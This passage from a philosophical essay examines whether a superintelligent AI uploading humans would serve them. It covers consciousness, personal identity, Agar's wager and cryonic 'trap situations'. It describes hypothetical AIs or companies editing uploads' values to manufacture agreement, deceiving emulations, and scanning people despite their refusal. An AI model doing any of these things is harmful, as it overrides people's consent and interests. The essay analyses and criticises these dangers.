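Even if uploads sincerely agree with the AI that runs them, for example about how it divides the servers, this may not show that they share its interests, because the AI could have caused the agreement. Bostrom and Shulman warn that whoever runs a digital mind could reprogram its goals directly, or experiment on copies of it to find out what persuades it. Chalmers raises the same danger even for an AI whose makers told it to fulfil human values, since it could succeed by changing those values.

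The uploads' agreement is evidence of shared interests only if they would be less likely to agree when their interests conflicted with the AI's. An AI that edits every dissenter will get complete agreement whether or not their interests conflict with its own. Hearing that all its uploads are satisfied therefore shouldn't make anyone more confident that it serves their interests. What the uploads wanted before the editing would be better evidence.

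Bradley and Saad show how a company could produce such agreement. Emma, the emulation in their story, will do work for OpenMind's customers, so the company wants her to be useful and obedient. When she has a thought the company considers dangerous, its software makes her feel stress or fear until she stops. The engineers also shape her values to feel authentic to her and make her averse to examining them, so she might say she loved her job if anyone asked.

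Emma's interests still differ from the company's. She would benefit from rest, true information and some say in how others treat her. OpenMind finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a holiday, so it repeatedly returns her to that state and deletes her memory of what has happened since. Running her while she sleeps would cost money. Bradley and Saad observe that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, not suffering itself. The company will look after her when that improves her work or its reputation, but otherwise it may not.

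OpenMind does much of this because it fears Emma. For example, it deceives her about whether she has escaped, to find out what she would do if she really did. A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from its uploads could skip such tests and let them think what they liked. It might still edit them to stop them complaining or make them work harder, and it would be better at this than any company.

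If editing makes the uploads sincerely want what the AI wants, their interests are arguably the same. This is most plausible if a person's good consists only in getting what she wants. Even on that view, the AI has prevented the original person from getting what she wanted and has done nothing for her in return. An upload could also approve of its existence and still be unhappy. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making minds that will probably be unhappy, however glad those minds would be to exist, since someone could have engineered their consent.

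Editing isn't always an abuse, since an upload might ask the AI to remove a craving for alcohol and be glad afterwards. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's real consent would be very hard to obtain, partly because the process that produces it has to begin before she can give it. An upload is in a better position, because the person who was scanned had values before the AI could edit her.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest using earlier saved states of a mind to approve or veto later changes. The AI could wake a copy of the woman as she was on the day of the scan, show her how her later self lives and let her decide. This would be a good safeguard if someone else kept the copy and ran the test. If the AI did both, it could choose what to show her, and if she objected, it could delete that copy and try different explanations on new copies until one agreed.

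### A superintelligence that was once human

The ruling superintelligence might itself be an upload. For example, a woman whose brain was scanned might improve her own mind until she far surpassed everyone else, then upload the rest of humanity. She would know what pain and loneliness are like. Chalmers thinks AIs based on humans would probably be less risky than other AIs, because their values would be familiar and we already understand the imperfections in those values.

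Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, discuss whom to upload first, a choice they compare to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They hope the resulting superintelligence would be benevolent and grateful to those who gave it "life", but they think it would probably turn malicious at some point because it would never die.

Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate is a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has been happy for a long time, avoids conflict and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. They would exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer, and use a long training period to get to know the candidates and let them change their minds. This screening might well keep out the worst people. But nobody can test how a candidate would behave with power over everyone, and Feygin and colleagues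 assume that the upload's experiences will keep shaping it. The upload might also be grateful only to the people who scanned it, not to the billions it later uploaded.

Dearnaley thinks it is a dangerous mistake to infer that an upload would serve human values because it has them. Stalin had human desires for security, admiration and obedience, and these often conflicted with other people's wish to stay alive. Having human desires doesn't make someone want other people to get what they want, which is why we have locks and police. Dearnaley says that wanting this for others is unusual enough that we have a special name for it, love, and even very good parents keep some wishes of their own. A mind that anyone could trust with absolute power would have no selfish desires at all, which would make it more like an angel than a good person.

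Dearnaley also rejects the argument that a digital dictator would be harmless because software can give him as many palaces and servants as he likes. Dictators, he argues, want to control how real people behave, and they rarely retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. A dictator who ruled over uploads could use torture, thought police and mind control more effectively than any dictator in history.

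Dearnaley admits that autocrats are a biased sample of humanity, since many fought hard for power. He also grants that most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, so they are generally less misaligned than an AI with an entirely alien goal. An upload who had never sought power might rule much better than Stalin. But a human ruler could also have motives for cruelty that an indifferent AI would lack, such as wanting revenge on an old enemy or wanting her subjects to adore her. Her human origin makes her more likely to run people as uploads for their own sake, but also more likely to run them to hurt them.

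One of Dearnaley's readers proposed making the upload safer by editing it. The reader argued that neuroscientists know a good deal about the brain and, with complete access to an emulation, might align it better than an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a more or less human mind, but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake. The researchers would be treating their future ruler much as OpenMind treats Emma, and if the upload found out, it would have less reason to be grateful.

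Another possibility is to upload many people at once, so that they can restrain each other as people do now. Dearnaley doubts that they would stay equal for long. Someone who raised her IQ to 1,000 would still be helpless if a person with Stalin's morals raised his to 10,000. He thinks a society of unequal minds would need a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. The uploads would then be safe because a benevolent AI was already protecting them, so the argument returns to premise 1.

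### Competition from designed minds

An uploaded human ruler might also have trouble staying human. Sotala explains that engineers could build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, whereas an upload would start with a brain that nobody had designed for this. She might have to test changes on thousands of copies of herself and delete the ones that went wrong. Rival AIs could be designed to hold a million items in working memory, compared with a handful for a person.

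Better algorithms would help the rivals more than they helped her. Sotala reports that computers became 43 million times faster at one planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. An upload can move to faster hardware without changing how she thinks, but to benefit fully from better algorithms, she would have to replace part of what the scan copied.

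If she hesitates to do this because she wants to keep her affection for people, a rival with no such scruples would improve faster and eventually take her servers. To keep up, she may have to give up one human trait after another, perhaps boredom first and then grief. The resulting superintelligence might remember being human but have none of the feelings that made people trust her. Ordinary uploads who wanted to become the AI's equals would face the same pressure.

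Uploads might be able to resist competitive pressure to change themselves. If they controlled most of the world's resources before capable rivals appeared, they could forbid designs they considered reckless, and they might find improvements that didn't change their characters. A ruler who controlled everything could stay as human as she liked, but her subjects would have no other powerful minds to enforce the law against her. A world with many powerful minds might give uploads some legal protection, but competition could force those uploads to change beyond recognition or drive their wages down to subsistence.

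## Whether an emulation would be conscious, and the same person

An upload that gives up boredom and grief to keep pace with its rivals may no longer be the person whose brain the AI scanned. But even an unaltered upload might not be that person, and might not be conscious. Suppose an AI scans the brain of a woman, Anna, destroying it in the process, and runs a perfect emulation of it. Being emulated can be better for Anna than dying only if the emulation is her and has experiences. Most of the 67 experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experiences.

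### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think a system is conscious if its parts affect each other in the right way, whatever the parts are made of. Biological theorists think consciousness is essentially biological. Chalmers favours functionalism. He concedes that nobody can explain how silicon would produce experiences, but points out that nobody can explain how neurons do either. He knows of no difference between the two that would rule silicon out.

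His main argument is a thought experiment in which tiny devices replace Anna's neurons one at a time:

1. Each device responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron would have. The rest of her brain carries on as before, and Anna behaves as she would have without the operation. She still says she is conscious.
2. By the time the last neuron is gone, her consciousness has either vanished at a single step, faded over many steps or stayed.
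3. It is very unlikely to have vanished at a single step, because replacing one neuron would have to take her from a full mental life to nothing. If the fatal step replaced something larger, a surgeon could replace that part in ten smaller steps, and we could ask the same question again.
4. It is also unlikely to have faded. Partway through, Anna might hear nothing or see only in black and white, yet she would go on praising the colours of a sunset and believe what she said.
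5. So her consciousness probably stayed, and a brain made entirely of devices can be conscious.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised. A simulated computer is a computer because computing depends only on organisation, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet because wetness depends on more than that. If consciousness is like computing, a good enough emulation will be conscious even if it is made by scanning a brain rather than gradually replacing it.

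The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, gives a reason to doubt the fourth step. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to notice what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do well. The devices would do everything for Anna, so she would never fail and might not notice that her mind was shrinking.

People can be wrong about their own experiences. Some patients whose brain damage has left them blind insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture, and doctors can find the damage that explains the false belief. Anna would have to be just as wrong while everything in her brain worked normally. A biological theorist could answer that devices don't have beliefs either, so less of Anna is left to be mistaken as her experiences fade. This makes the fading easier to accept, but the theorist must then explain what a half-replaced Anna believes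 when she says she can see red.

The argument also applies only to perfect replacements. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, no program will match them. An emulation that left out hormones wouldn't have the same organisation as Anna's brain, so the argument wouldn't show that it was conscious.

Ordinary computers raise a further doubt. If silicon circuits replace Anna's neurons inside her head, each circuit physically acts on its neighbours, but a computer might store all her neurons as numbers and update them one after another. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, reports that some theorists think an emulation's parts would have to interact as the brain's parts do, which might require specially designed "neuromorphic" hardware. An AI that took this doubt seriously could build such hardware.

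### The case that consciousness needs a living brain

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for thought. He imagined himself in a locked room where people pass him notes in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses a rule book in English to work out which symbols to write in reply. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle thought computers are in the same position, since they also follow rules for handling symbols that mean nothing to them.

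Many of Searle's critics reply that he is only one part of the system. Anna understands English although no single neuron in her brain does, and perhaps the whole room understands Chinese in the same way. The rule book is also unlike an emulation, because it describes conversations rather than a brain. In response, Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, arranged like the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* compares Searle's argument to an earlier one by the philosopher Ned Block, who found it implausible that a nation of people could form a single mind by exchanging signals as neurons do.

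These examples rely on our sense that pipes and crowds are the wrong kind of thing to have a mind. An intelligent being made of silicon might feel the same about a brain made of cells. Since nobody knows how cells produce consciousness, our sense that pipes couldn't produce it is fairly weak evidence that they couldn't.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a biological view that depends less on such intuitions. He argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive by constantly predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that emotions and the basic feeling of being a self arise from this regulation. Neurons are also living cells that take in energy and rebuild their own parts. Seth therefore doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as we can separate software from the computer that runs it. A simulated stomach can't digest a meal, however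 accurate it is, and if Seth is right, a simulated brain might likewise model all the processes that make Anna conscious without having any experiences.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield has raised a related objection, that neurons are not fixed components because they keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry behind these changes, which would take more detail but no new kind of technology. This answers the worry that an emulation would leave something out, but Seth could accept that the simulation was complete and still deny that a simulated metabolism keeps anything alive.

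The dispute is largely about whether consciousness is more like digestion, which a computer can only simulate, or more like calculation, which it can actually do. Every being we confidently call conscious is alive, as Seth's view predicts. But functionalists would expect this too, because nobody has yet built a machine organised like a human brain. Supporters of emulation accept that the matter is open. According to *Sims and Vulnerability*, Anders Sandberg, one of the main proponents of emulation, says its feasibility depends on philosophical issues, including functionalism.

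Asking an emulation whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the dispute. Agar points out that uploads will insist they are conscious even if Searle is right, since an upload that exactly copies the processes behind Anna's speech will say whatever she would have said. He also suggests that speeding up an upload might make it lose consciousness, because the brain's fastest processes, such as those that keep us from falling over, are unconscious. This seems less worrying if the AI speeds up the whole emulation equally, since Anna's conscious thoughts would still be slow compared with her reflexes.

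### Whether the upload would be Anna

Even if Anna's upload is conscious, it may not be Anna. Chalmers asks us to imagine a twin who matches someone molecule for molecule. If Anna had such a twin, the twin would have the same kind of experiences as her, but if someone killed Anna and spared the twin, Anna would still be dead. Whether Anna would survive uploading depends on what has to continue over time for someone to remain the same person.

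On the bodily view, a person survives only if a living brain or organism continues. On the psychological view, her memories, character and plans have to continue, with each stage causing the next in the right way. Closest-continuer theorists add that if there are several candidates, the person is whichever is most closely related to her earlier self. The philosopher Barry Dainton requires a continuous stream of consciousness, or at least the potential for one, since people survive dreamless sleep. Derek Parfit thought that identity isn't what matters, and that we should care about psychological continuity even when it doesn't make someone the same person.

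| View | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan | Scan that leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Anna dies during the process | Anna dies | Anna lives on in her body, and the upload is someone else |
| Psychological | Anna survives | Anna survives | Both have a claim to be Anna |
| Closest continuer | Anna survives | Anna survives | Anna lives on in her body, and the upload is someone else |
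| Continuous consciousness | Anna survives | Anna dies | Anna lives on in her body, and the upload is someone else |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

The views in every row but the first assume that the upload is conscious. The views differ most on destructive scans, which are also the most likely way for an AI to upload billions of people quickly.

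Chalmers sets out one argument that a destructive scan kills the person scanned and another that it doesn't. The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that leaves Anna alive while her upload runs on a server. Most people would say that the original woman is Anna and the upload is a copy. But if the upload isn't Anna while her brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the upload into her. A closest-continuer theorist will say that it does, because it removes the better candidate for being Anna. On this view, whether the upload is Anna depends on what happened to a brain somewhere else, which many people find hard to believe.

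The optimistic argument starts with gradual replacement. Suppose devices replace 1% of Anna's brain each month for 100 months. If she survives each month's operation, she survives all of them. Anyone who denies that she survives has to say that one 1% kills her, or that she survives less and less as the months go by. Chalmers thinks the second answer would raise the question of whether the normal replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us too. A bodily theorist can reply that the body replaces living tissue with living tissue, whereas the devices aren't alive.

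If Anna survives, the surgeon could do the same thing in hours, then in seconds, and finally all at once, which amounts to a destructive scan. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should reply that the intermediate stages matter. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one by one, we naturally call the result the same ship, but if they build a duplicate from scratch, they have arguably made a new one.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider have another objection to destructive scans. Anna would be in her body in Australia at one moment and on a computer in the United States the next, without passing through anywhere in between, and they doubt that objects can do this. Chalmers answers that universities can, and suggests that an official decree might have moved Yale to New Haven instantly. But whether Anna is alive doesn't seem to depend on what people decide, as a university's location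 partly does.

On Parfit's view, we don't have to choose between the two arguments. He considers a case in which each half of a person's brain goes on working in a different body. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, because they aren't identical to each other, but it would be strange to think this was as bad for the original person as dying. Parfit concluded that what the original person should care about survives in both. By the same reasoning, a destructive scan would give Anna what matters even if the upload wasn't strictly her. The view is harder to accept when the original is still around. Suppose doctors scan Anna, start her upload and then tell her that she has a few days to live. Parfit, writing about a similar case with a teleporter, thought that having a replica was about as good as ordinary survival, but few people in Anna's position would find this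 much comfort.

Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive scans but is confident only that gradual uploading is the safest kind. He also has some sympathy for the view that there are no deep facts about survival, only various connections between earlier and later minds, which we care about to different degrees. If that view is right, and people came to care about their future uploads as they now care about their future biological selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

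### What philosophers and neuroscientists think

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020 and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. About 1,016 gave a view on mind uploading, which the survey described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, 27.5% favoured survival and 18.4% gave another answer.

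The answers don't show whether those who chose death doubted that the upload would be conscious or that it would be the same person. Opinion was much more evenly split on a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. A teleported person would have a living brain, so doubts about consciousness may explain part of the difference between the two results, though not exactly the same people answered both questions. Only 33.0% favoured functionalism about consciousness, and 67.1% said that Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese. Even so, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 26.8% rejected or leaned against it.

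Opinions about survival depend heavily on which theory of identity someone holds. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey, 67% of philosophers with a psychological view said a person survives the teleporter, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, though some didn't finish. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation made from a preserved animal brain could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour, and a 62% chance if scientists had also recorded from that animal's brain cells beforehand. These estimates are about memory, and an emulation could have all of Anna's memories without being conscious or being her.

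The 67 experts Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 were much more confident about consciousness. Their median estimate of the probability that conscious computer systems are possible in principle was 90%, and they thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to be conscious. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The survey's result is compatible with the philosophers' pessimism, because someone can think both that Anna's upload would be conscious and that Anna would be dead.

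### Agar's wager

Agar argues that a person can decide against uploading without settling the debate about consciousness. He presents the decision as a bet on whether Searle is right or the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to become vastly more intelligent by moving their minds onto computers.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
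|---|---|---|
| Keep your brain | You live, with the enhancements that a biological brain allows | You live, and avoid dying for nothing |
| Upload, destroying your brain | You live, with much greater enhancements | You die |

Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% sure Kurzweil is right should refuse to upload. He expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will keep people healthy for centuries, so they will have a lot to lose. He also thinks they will gain less from uploading than its supporters claim. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, an enhanced biological brain could give people a long life, good health and an easy time learning languages without uploading. Someone who became millions of times more intelligent might even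 stop caring about her children.

Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that so many actions carry some risk of death that we can't avoid them all. This is a good reply to Agar's claim that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain of surviving it. But Agar also says we must weigh the probabilities, and a 20% risk is far higher than the risk of driving to work. Levy also thinks the risk is lower than Agar recognises.

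Let *p* be the chance that Anna survives uploading, *U* the value of her life as an upload and *B* the value of the life she would have if she kept her brain. If being dead counts as zero, uploading is the better bet only when *p* × *U* is greater than *B*. If *p* is 80%, her uploaded life would have to be more than 1.25 times as good as her biological one. Doubts about identity lower *p*. If there is an 80% chance that the upload is conscious and, given that, a 60% chance that it is her, *p* falls to 48%, and her uploaded life would have to be more than twice as good.

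In the examples below, which use invented numbers, every year of life is equally good.

| Anna's situation | Years left if she keeps her brain | Years as an upload, if she survives | Uploading is the better bet if her chance of survival is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine has defeated ageing | 1,000 | 1,200 | 83% |
| She is healthy but will age normally | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| She will die within a month | 1/12 | 500 | 0.02% |

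Agar's advice is right for the first Anna unless she is very confident that she would survive. The second Anna has a harder choice. She might reasonably value the next 50 years, with the people and plans she already has, much more than 50 years in the distant future. The third Anna has little reason to refuse unless she thinks her life as an upload might be worse than death. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people with a terminal illness, since they have little or nothing to lose.

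The wager therefore gives Anna the strongest reason to refuse when the AI is benevolent. A superintelligence that can emulate a brain can probably cure most diseases, and if it cares about Anna, it will cure hers whether or not she agrees to a scan. If the AI is going to wipe out humanity anyway, her alternative is death, so the wager gives her almost no reason to refuse, but she has much more reason to fear what the AI will do with her upload.

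### What a benevolent AI would do

A benevolent AI that wasn't sure whether people survive uploading would have a strong reason not to scan healthy people destructively, since it could keep them well in their bodies while it learned more. It could later offer gradual replacement to anyone who wanted to become software. If someone was dying of a disease it couldn't yet cure, it could preserve her brain and put off the decision. Chalmers says it is natural to compare reviving a preserved brain with waking someone from a long coma, so preservation would keep open a safer option than uploading. A destructive scan would make sense as a last resort for someone who wanted it.

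The AI would also avoid hurting any existing uploads, or deleting them for convenience, as long as they might be conscious. But it wouldn't replace all of humanity with them. If it did and biological theorists were right, nobody would be left to enjoy the world it had made, and the AI might never find out, because the emulations would still say they were happy.

Suppose the AI becomes 99% confident that people survive a destructive scan, and offers one to Anna. She can't check this the way she might check a surgeon's record. Patients who wake up and recognise their families have survived the operation, but uploads would appear to wake up and recognise their families even if Searle or the bodily theorists were right. Chalmers predicts that most people will stop worrying once they have friends who have gone through partial replacement and seem the same as ever. He is probably right, and consent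 would then be much easier to obtain, but the friends would seem the same whether or not they were conscious.

The AI's confidence might also rest partly on a view about what matters. If it agrees with Parfit and is certain that Anna's memories and character will continue, it may conclude that she has nothing to fear. Anna could believe everything it tells her about the procedure and still want her living body to go on. If there is no deeper fact about survival, nothing the AI knows shows that she is wrong to want that.

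Religion gives some people another reason to refuse. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who were certain of an afterlife approved of uploading less than those who were unsure or didn't believe in one. A dying man who expects to go to heaven might see a scan as an attempt to keep him from it, or as a way of making an impostor. The AI may be sure he is wrong, but doctors are often just as sure when an adult refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and they generally let him refuse. Scanning him anyway would save his life if the AI is right that he would survive as the upload, but otherwise it would kill him against his will, even if the upload later thanked the AI.

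## Whether an emulated life is better than death

Even someone who has no religious objection to a scan and is sure she would survive it as herself has to ask whether the life afterwards would be better than dying. Suppose Anna has an illness that neither her doctors nor the AI can cure. On a widely held view, death is bad for her because it deprives her of good things she would otherwise have had, such as more summers or the chance to see her daughter grow up. If the AI emulates her, she gets at least some of these instead of none, so it seems that she can only gain.

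### From the freezer to the scanner

This argument goes back to the physics instructor Robert Ettinger, who made the first serious proposal for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). The philosopher Daniel Story, in *Cryonics* (2024), quotes Ettinger's remark that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave". Ettinger reasoned that people who were frozen would at worst stay dead, as they would have if buried, and at best wake up to a far longer life. He thought the possible gain was so large that even a small chance of it was worth taking.

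Cryonics has two drawbacks that complicate the bet. The first is price, which Story puts at $80,000 or more. *Dying to Live* (Buben, 2023) gives $200,000 for a whole body at Alcor, though most customers pay through life insurance. The second is that some people would have to give up part of their lives, because preservation works best before the brain deteriorates. Buben describes the mathematician Thomas Donaldson, who had a brain tumour and asked the California courts in the early 1990s for the right to be preserved before it killed him, but lost. An AI that scanned people for free at the moment of death would remove both drawbacks.

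Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, applies similar reasoning to uploads. He thinks chemicals could keep a brain intact for millennia, until someone can decode and emulate it, and he argues that we should regard this preservation as a life-saving medical procedure.

In game theory terms, Ettinger claims that freezing weakly dominates burial, which means it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. Here is the same claim about Anna's scan.

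| | The scan fails, or nobody runs it | The upload runs and has a good life |
|---|---|---|
| Anna accepts | She is dead | She lives on |
| Anna refuses | She is dead | She is dead |

If these are the only possibilities, Anna doesn't need to know how likely the good one is. Even a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify the scan, provided she loses nothing by having it. Defenders of cryonics can use this argument to recommend cryonics while admitting that revival will probably never happen.

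### Trap situations

Story argues that the table is missing a column. He defines a trap situation as one in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and she cannot end it. Someone in agony who will recover isn't in a trap, and neither is someone who can still choose to die. His present-day examples are people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression, and prisoners being slowly tortured to death.

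He gives two examples of how a revived person could end up in one. In the first, future humans or a superintelligent AI bring her back, keep her alive and study her in agonising ways without qualms. An AI might have several reasons to want such research, and Story adds that a revived person would be a rare source of knowledge about the past. In the second, a technology company runs her as an upload in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed. She finds it unbearably tedious, but the company makes money from its residents and won't let them end their lives. It runs the world for 50 years, which she experiences as 500,000.

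If either of these could happen to Anna, the table needs a third column in which accepting leaves her worse off than dead. Accepting then doesn't dominate refusing, because it is no longer at least as good in every case. This holds even if that outcome is very unlikely, because dominance depends only on which outcomes are possible.

Story sets aside the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners plan to punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because no evidence supports it. He also sets aside a botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before the person dies for good, since that is nearly the same as never waking up. He takes his two examples more seriously because we know that intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it suits them, and that companies already run virtual worlds some people find tedious.

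The objection assumes that some lives are worse than death. According to Story, all the main theories of why death is bad allow this. If death is bad because it deprives people of good things, it isn't bad for someone who has only misery ahead. Epicureans think death is never bad for the person who dies, because she no longer exists. Others think ceasing to exist is a harm in its own right, on top of anything the person misses. On that view, Anna might be better off as a slightly unhappy upload than dead, but the extra harm of death would have to be enormous to outweigh 500,000 years of misery.

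Some people say they would rather suffer forever than stop existing, so they would accept the strong version of premise 4, that any emulated life is better than none. In an earlier essay, also called *Cryonics*, Story (2022) calls this preference unreasonable. Reasonable or not, people form it without having suffered for very long, and an upload who changed her mind after a year of torture would have no way to end her existence.

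### Weighing the chances

Once a trap is possible, Anna has to compare chances. Let *p* be the chance of a good life that lasts *G* years, and *q* the chance of a trap that lasts *T* years. If each year in the trap is as bad as a good year is good, and death counts as zero, the expected value of the scan is

*p* × *G* − *q* × *T*

This is above zero, and the scan is a good bet on average, when *q* is less than *p* × *G* ÷ *T*.

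Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anna has a 10% chance of 1,000 good years, a 0.02% chance of 500,000 years as bad as the good ones are good, and an 89.98% chance of staying dead. The chance of a good life is worth 100 good years on average, but the chance of a bad life is worth 100 bad years, which cancels the whole benefit.

The result is very sensitive to how long and how intense the two lives are.

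| Good life (10% chance) | Trap | Chance of the trap that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 500,000 years, equally bad | 0.02% |
| 1,000 years | 500,000 years, ten times as bad | 0.002% |
| 500,000 years | 500,000 years, equally bad | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 50 years, equally bad | No chance is high enough |

The third row matters because an AI that cared about Anna could also run her at 10,000 times normal speed, making a good life as long as a bad one. Comparing a good life of human length with a trap of astronomical length therefore exaggerates the danger, unless there is reason to expect traps to last longer. One possible reason is that good experiences become less valuable with repetition. Anna might have done everything she wanted after 1,000 years, in which case another 499,000 would add much less. People also get used to some kinds of misery, but an AI that wanted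 Anna to keep reacting to pain could restore her to an earlier state whenever she began to adapt.

Defenders of cryonics sometimes try to avoid this arithmetic by claiming an even larger benefit. According to Buben, the bioethicist David Shaw calls the choice a "Cryonic Wager", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth any finite sacrifice. Shaw thinks the benefits of cryonics are "virtually infinite" because technology might extend a life indefinitely. But it might also keep someone trapped indefinitely, and if both an infinite gain and an infinite loss are possible, the expected value is undefined. Story compares this problem to a common reply to Pascal, that someone who believes in God for selfish reasons might go to hell for it.

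Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q*. In his earlier essay, Story compares cryonics to a bet with unknown chances of winning or losing unknown sums, and he thinks it is arguably safer and better to stay out. Staying out is certainly safer, but it isn't necessarily better, because someone who knows nothing about the odds has no more reason to think the bet is bad than to think it is good. She does have a reason to refuse if she dislikes risk, just as people who dislike risk buy insurance that will probably cost them more than it pays out. Story makes a weaker claim in his later paper. He says cryonics could still be a good gamble, but its supporters have to argue that traps are unlikely enough and can't simply claim that they have nothing to lose.

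### Whether traps are too unlikely to matter

One reply is that traps are extremely improbable. This may be true of Story's first example if the AI uploads everyone. A handful of frozen people from the twenty-first century would be valuable specimens, but one upload among eight billion would not be. If the AI picked 10,000 people at random for painful experiments, Anna's chance of being one of them would be about 1 in 800,000, well below the 1 in 5,000 that cancelled her benefit in the example.

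The virtual world is harder to dismiss, because its rules apply to everyone who lives there. If the AI runs a badly designed world and doesn't let anyone leave, Anna's chance of being trapped is close to the chance that this world doesn't suit her. A poor scanning method would also affect many people at once. In one case from Story's earlier essay, preservation damages a woman's brain, and she wakes with severe, incurable dementia while advanced technology keeps her alive for centuries. Uploads made from incomplete scans could be in the same position.

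Another reply is that a society able to revive people would also be morally advanced and would never let them fall into a trap. Story says this may be true, but nobody can know. According to Buben, Thau considers the possibility that a future society would revive people only to use or abuse them. Applied to an AI, the reply assumes that a more capable mind will be kinder, which Tipler tried and failed to prove.

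Story also points out that good intentions don't rule out traps. The virtual world might forbid suicide because most residents who want to die are in a crisis and will later be glad that someone stopped them. But a person from our century would be very different from the average resident, and the same rule might keep her in a life she will never come to want. An AI could make this mistake out of kindness, by being so sure that Anna will adjust that it keeps waiting for her to do so.

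A third reply is that the same worry would count against saving ordinary lives. A doctor who cures a child of malaria gives her decades in which someone might kidnap and torture her, yet nobody regards this as a reason to withhold the drugs. If a small chance of being trapped in a terrible situation made death preferable, we would have to give up medicine and stop having children.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the mere possibility of a trap as decisive. But the same calculation gives different results for the child and for Anna. We know from billions of examples how human lives usually go, so the child's doctor has very good reason to think her life will be worth living. The worst she could suffer is also limited, because bodies wear out and no torture victim has ever been kept alive for even 200 years. Anna has no record of past uploads to consult, and her suffering as an upload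 would have no such limit.

A very long life also gives an upload more time to fall into a trap, which by definition she can't choose to leave. If her chance of falling into one is 0.01% each year, it adds up to about 10% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000. These figures assume that the yearly risk stays the same. If it halves every century as institutions improve, her total risk stays below about 2% however long she lives. The safety of an extremely long life therefore depends on how stable its good conditions are, which matters much less to someone with 40 years left.

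Refusing to be uploaded might not protect Anna. Ettinger could treat the grave as a certainty because nobody can revive a body that has rotted, but a superintelligence might scan Anna's brain in the minutes after her death even if she had refused. The AIs most likely to trap her are also the most likely to ignore her refusal. Refusing only helps her if the AI asks first and keeps its word, but would give her a bad life as an emulation if she agreed.

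### Choosing a life she cannot imagine

Story's second objection concerns the good outcomes. He borrows the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and also changes what they care about. Having a first child is the usual example. A woman can't learn from reading what motherhood will be like for her, and her present wish to travel the world is a poor guide to how she will feel once she has a baby.

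Waking up in the distant future would probably be transformative in the same way. Story imagines someone from 400 BCE trying to judge whether he would benefit from living in the United States today. He might benefit a great deal, but he knows too little about such a life, and about how it would change him, to be confident. Story concludes that we can't confidently judge how good or bad revived people's lives would be. He doesn't predict that they will have trouble fitting in. So Anna can't simply enter "1,000 good years" in her calculation.

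The objection has less force when the alternative is death. A woman deciding whether to have a child compares two good lives, and small errors could change the answer. Anna only needs to know whether her life as an upload would be worth living, and she may be able to judge that reasonably without picturing the life itself. The man from 400 BCE could learn that Americans seldom watch their children die and that surgeons put patients to sleep before cutting them open. Those facts would be good evidence that his life there would be bearable, even if he couldn't understand how people there spent their days.

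An AI that uploads living people could also make the change smaller than it would be for people who had been frozen. Anna would wake up within days, perhaps with her family and in a copy of her own street. She would still have to get used to being a program that someone can pause or copy, and earlier uploads could tell her what adjusting was like. But their preferences would already have changed by then, and an AI could have changed them on purpose.

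Story accepts that a person can rationally choose an experience like this to discover what it is like and who she will become, and he notes that many cryonics customers have this motive. Curiosity is a good reason for Anna to accept if she feels it, but it would be a strange reason for an AI to scan someone who isn't curious.

### When the AI is the danger

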